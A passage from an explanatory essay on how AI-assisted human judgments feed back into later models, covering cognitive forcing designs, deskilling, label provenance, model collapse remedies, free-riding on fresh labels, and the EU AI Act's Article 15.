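Other tests of forcing have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained deliberate errors. People who first had to identify the plan's assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts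 than people who had to imagine changing one of its steps, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt.

Users tend not to appreciate the designs that protect them. Ghosh and colleagues found that people rated the imagine-a-change prompt as more helpful, although it worked less well. Buçinca and colleagues found that people considered the forcing designs more complex, and that those who liked a design more did worse with it when the AI was wrong. The average difference in liking was small, 3.6 against 3.8 out of 5, and could be due to chance. Still, a developer who chose designs by user ratings would tend to remove the protection, much as training on ratings can favour flattery.

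In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read descriptions of medical consultations trusted doctors less for using diagnostic AI, unless the doctors had first made their own assessment.

A clinic could also use people's judgment without showing them the model's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two most likely answers to hard questions improved by 17 points when the model was right, but not significantly when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers did not show this imbalance. Similarly, a radiologist might report whether there is a shadow in the lower left lung, and software would combine that report with the model's prediction.

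### Practice without the AI

Deciding before they see the AI's answer gives doctors some practice, but they may try less hard if they know it is coming. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task without AI, and that employers rotate them between assisted and unassisted versions of it.

Aviation has the longest experience with this remedy. In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the FAA encourages American airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions permit, including whole departures and arrivals at least periodically. But it advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them, and it suggests no number itself. EASA, its European counterpart, also gives nonbinding advice on manual flying.

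ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on pilot training, cites a NASA study that found that cognitive skills, such as navigating and recognising failures, erode quickly without practice. Reading a scan is more like these skills than like steadying an aircraft. A clinic that copied the airlines should therefore have its doctors make whole diagnoses without AI, as well as keep up their manual technique.

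Practice may not be enough. In the months after the Polish colonoscopy centres introduced AI, their doctors did 47 percent of their examinations without it, far more practice than most employers would arrange. If the AI caused the fall in their detection rate, that practice didn't prevent it. A loss of vigilance would explain this, since repetition alone doesn't make people pay attention.

Another approach is to make people aware of how they use AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practised fractions, most with an AI assistant that gave full answers only on request. Between problems, some saw a message about how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. Their odds of requesting a full answer were about half those of people who saw no message, and their odds of solving a problem on a later test without AI were about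 50 percent higher. Both results are borderline because their margins of error extend to no effect. Offering points for using less help didn't significantly change either outcome.

AI assistance can also be designed to teach better. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) describes driving assistance that steers learners into situations they can learn from. In simulator studies with 60 learners, it improved their unassisted driving up to seven times as much as standard assistance did, with half as many collisions as practising alone. The learners were beginners at parking or racing, so the result provides little evidence about how to keep an expert's skill.

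### Marking and keeping labels

A clinic can treat assisted and unaided labels differently only if it knows which labels were assisted. For each diagnosis, it would record whether the doctor saw a model's answer, which version of the model gave it, what the answer was, and what the doctor had entered beforehand. This is easy if the clinic's own software displays the model's answer. Similar records would miss a paid annotator's use of a chatbot in another window.

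If the clinic in the tumour illustration trained only on unaided estimates, and its doctors didn't learn from the model, the bias would drop from 10 millimetres to 2 with the second model. With assisted estimates, it would still be close to 3 after ten rounds.

A clinic that hasn't marked its labels might try to clean them by discarding diagnoses that look implausible. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) shows how such filtering can backfire in language models trained on their predecessors' text. When each generation kept only the half of the text that the model rated most likely, 5 percent of the rare words remained after ten generations, compared with 57 percent when each generation kept a random half. A similar filter would tend to remove the unusual pneumonia from the clinic's records, because a correct diagnosis of it would look like a mistake.

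Keeping older data is a more promising remedy. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing each round's data with adding to them. In their mathematical model, every round of generated data brings some new random error. If the new data replace the old, these errors add up, and after ten rounds the model's error is ten times what it was at the start. If the data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the total, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/i². The total is then

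1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

times the initial error, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

As predicted, small language models got steadily worse when the researchers replaced their training data, but did not get worse when the data accumulated. Even with accumulated data, models that generate faces slowly deteriorated and stopped producing details such as glasses.

Later work has added conditions. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves that in a related model, the error eventually rises from round to round even when data accumulates, but to no more than about 2.6 times its initial level. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on the accumulated mixture can end up worse than one trained only on the real data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) covers cases where developers first use the data to choose which variables a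 model may use. If they drop a variable that matters, accumulation can't make up for the loss. But *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) shows for a simple statistical model that developers can sometimes avoid collapse without knowing which samples are real, even as the real share shrinks toward zero.

Most of this theory is about random errors, but the clinic's main problem is an error that its doctors share with the model. Suppose the clinic in the tumour illustration has one year of estimates from before it used AI, with the doctors' bias of 2, and adds a year of assisted estimates each round. If it trains on all its data, its second model has a bias of 5.2, compared with 8.4 if it trains on only the latest year. But keeping all the data also means keeping the estimates influenced by the first model. After five rounds, both methods give a bias of 4.6, and after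 ten, keeping everything gives 4.3, compared with 2.9 for keeping only the latest year.

If the doctors also learn from each model, keeping all the estimates is better, with a bias of about 4.9 after ten rounds instead of 6. In either case, the clinic would do best to keep the old estimates and drop the assisted ones, which it can do only if it has marked which ones were assisted.

Old data also go out of date. Le trained language models on facts about 2,000 fictional people who sometimes moved to another city. When 40 percent of the people moved between model generations and 30 percent of the training text was fresh, models that started from their predecessor's parameters named a former city for 21 percent of the people, compared with 8 percent for models trained from scratch. Inherited parameters differ from archived data, but a clinic faces a similar tradeoff with its oldest records, which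 are free of AI influence but may predate a new disease.

### Changing how the next model learns

The clinic could train on verified outcomes, such as measurements made after surgery. In the tumour illustration, giving these outcomes a tenth of the weight in each label was enough to eventually remove both biases. The clinic should choose the cases to verify at random, and not only from the patients its model flagged. It should also keep some verified cases out of training to test the next model.

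Where outcomes are unavailable, developers can try to correct for what the system showed people. Suppose a platform shows one video to 900 randomly chosen people and another to 100. If 180 people watch the first and 30 watch the second, the first has six times as many views, but the second is the better one to recommend because 30 percent of the people who were shown it watched it, compared with 20 percent for the first. Krauth and colleagues use causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to make such corrections in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022).

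Real platforms target their recommendations, so the correction also has to account for why each person saw a video. It cannot work for a video that nobody saw. Random exploration provides the missing data by occasionally showing people videos the model wouldn't have chosen, but it makes some recommendations worse.

For the clinic, exploration would mean hiding the model's answer in some cases. If the model raises doctors' accuracy from 80 to 86 percent and the clinic hides its answer in 500 cases a year, about 30 more patients a year will be misdiagnosed. Having doctors decide before they see the model's answer avoids most of this harm, because they still see it before they treat anyone.

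Regularization needs no new data, but it is poorly suited to measurements because it shrinks the predictions. In the tumour illustration, a penalty of δ = 0.1 would make the first model's influence fade faster, but the predictions for a 30-millimetre tumour would settle at 21 millimetres.

### Using other models and other people's ratings

If doctors use different models, they are less likely to learn the same mistake. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno propose, as a hypothesis to test, that people's decisions will become most alike when a few providers dominate, their systems give similar advice, and users have little access to other expertise.

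Buying models from several companies may not provide much variety, as Ross and colleagues' trading scenarios suggested. Models can also learn from one another. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes a group of models that train on each other's output and collapse. A model outside the group that learns partly from it can collapse too, even if most of its own training data are real. A clinic that wants independent second opinions should therefore ask what each model learned from, as well as who sells it.

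To include the interests of people who never rate anything, developers would have to collect ratings from those harmed by the decisions, since more varied models would not bring those interests in. The planning officer's city could ask neighbours to rate approved projects a year later and include their ratings in the training data. As a related safeguard, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the person who reviews an AI's output should not benefit from approving it.

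No one seems to have tested whether collecting ratings from affected outsiders keeps the harm to them represented in a feedback loop. These ratings would be hard to collect when nobody can identify the people affected, such as strangers who later catch a resistant infection. An infection specialist might have to rate antibiotic prescriptions on their behalf.

### Is there still an independent baseline?

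Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno object to remedies that rely on clean data. Developers can keep a training set clean, but this "cannot restore the independence of the behaviour that produces it". If AI has already changed how people think, it also influences the answers they give without its help.

In the tumour illustration, suppose the clinic trains only on unaided estimates, but the doctors still see the model's answers afterwards and move a fifth of the way toward them in each round. The second model's bias is 2, as before, but the doctors' own bias has already risen to 3.6 because they learned from the first model. The doctors and later models end up with a bias of about 3.3. That is much lower than the 6 they would reach with assisted labels, but the bias never returns to 2, even though every label in the training data is unaided.

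The objection is strongest where human opinion is the only standard, as with taste, tone or what counts as a fair apology. It also holds for professionals who trained with AI from the beginning, because they have no earlier judgment to recover. It is weaker for labels recorded before the model existed, because they remain independent of it even if they gradually become less relevant.

The objection doesn't apply to outcomes that nobody's judgment determines. A laboratory culture will grow the same bacteria whatever the doctor believes about the scan, and a tumour measured after surgery is the same size whether or not everyone overestimated it. Such outcomes can correct both the model and the doctors, if the doctors learn of them. But doctors usually decide which patients to test and how to treat them, so human judgment still affects the data. Testing a random sample of patients removes the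 effect of choosing whom to test. The effect of treatment decisions remains whenever treatment changes the outcome, as it did for the heart patients whom nurses phoned.

The objection means that labels people produce without AI help are a weaker remedy than they look, though it doesn't show that the loop is unstoppable. Fields without independent outcomes to check judgments against therefore have the most reason to protect people's judgment before it changes.

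### Who pays for fresh knowledge?

Suppose 20 clinics use the same company's model, and one of them could spend $10,000 on unaided labels. The labels would make the next model worth $2,000 more to each clinic, or $40,000 more in all. The clinic that paid would lose $8,000, so it would rather wait for another clinic to pay. The company could collect a share from each clinic and buy the labels itself, but it has less reason to do so if its customers can't tell whether the model has improved.

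Le mathematically models a similar problem across a whole population. People can find out a fact for themselves, which takes effort, or ask an AI, which takes almost none. Whatever they write becomes training data for the next AI. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and the effort of finding out subtracts 0.3, so people who find out always end up with 0.7. If the AI is right more than 70 percent of the time, asking it gives a better result on average. Fewer people then find things out, so less fresh knowledge reaches the next AI and its accuracy falls. Below 70 percent, people go back to finding out. The AI's accuracy settles at 70 percent, and people are no better off than they were without it.

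This result changes when checking is easy. If checking the AI's answer reduces a person's benefit by only 0.05, and people look further only when the answer is wrong, the AI's accuracy and people's average benefit both settle at about 0.93. People check because they benefit from it, and their checking also gives the next AI correct data. This is a reason to build AI systems that link each claim to a source the user can quickly inspect.

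Le derived these results from equations and confirmed them in simulations, but has not tested them on real users. The results depend on finding out being equally hard for everyone. If it isn't, the people who find it hardest do benefit from the AI, even without checking. The model also leaves out employers and professional bodies, which can require some unaided work.

### A legal duty to address feedback loops

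The law could make developers bear some of these costs. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act deals directly with feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go into use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures to address any such loops.

It is less clear whether this covers a company that trains a separate new model every January, since none of these models learns while in use. The article also doesn't specify a remedy. A developer might mark the labels doctors made with AI help and consider the duty fulfilled, even if the doctors' own judgment was still drifting.

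Other parts of the Act concern the doctors. Mitchell and colleagues note that it requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems and requires overseers to stay alert to automation bias. They add that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically do this at every decision.

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to begin in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Under the proposed timetable, the supplier of the clinic's diagnostic model might train two more models on the doctors' diagnoses before the duty applied to it.
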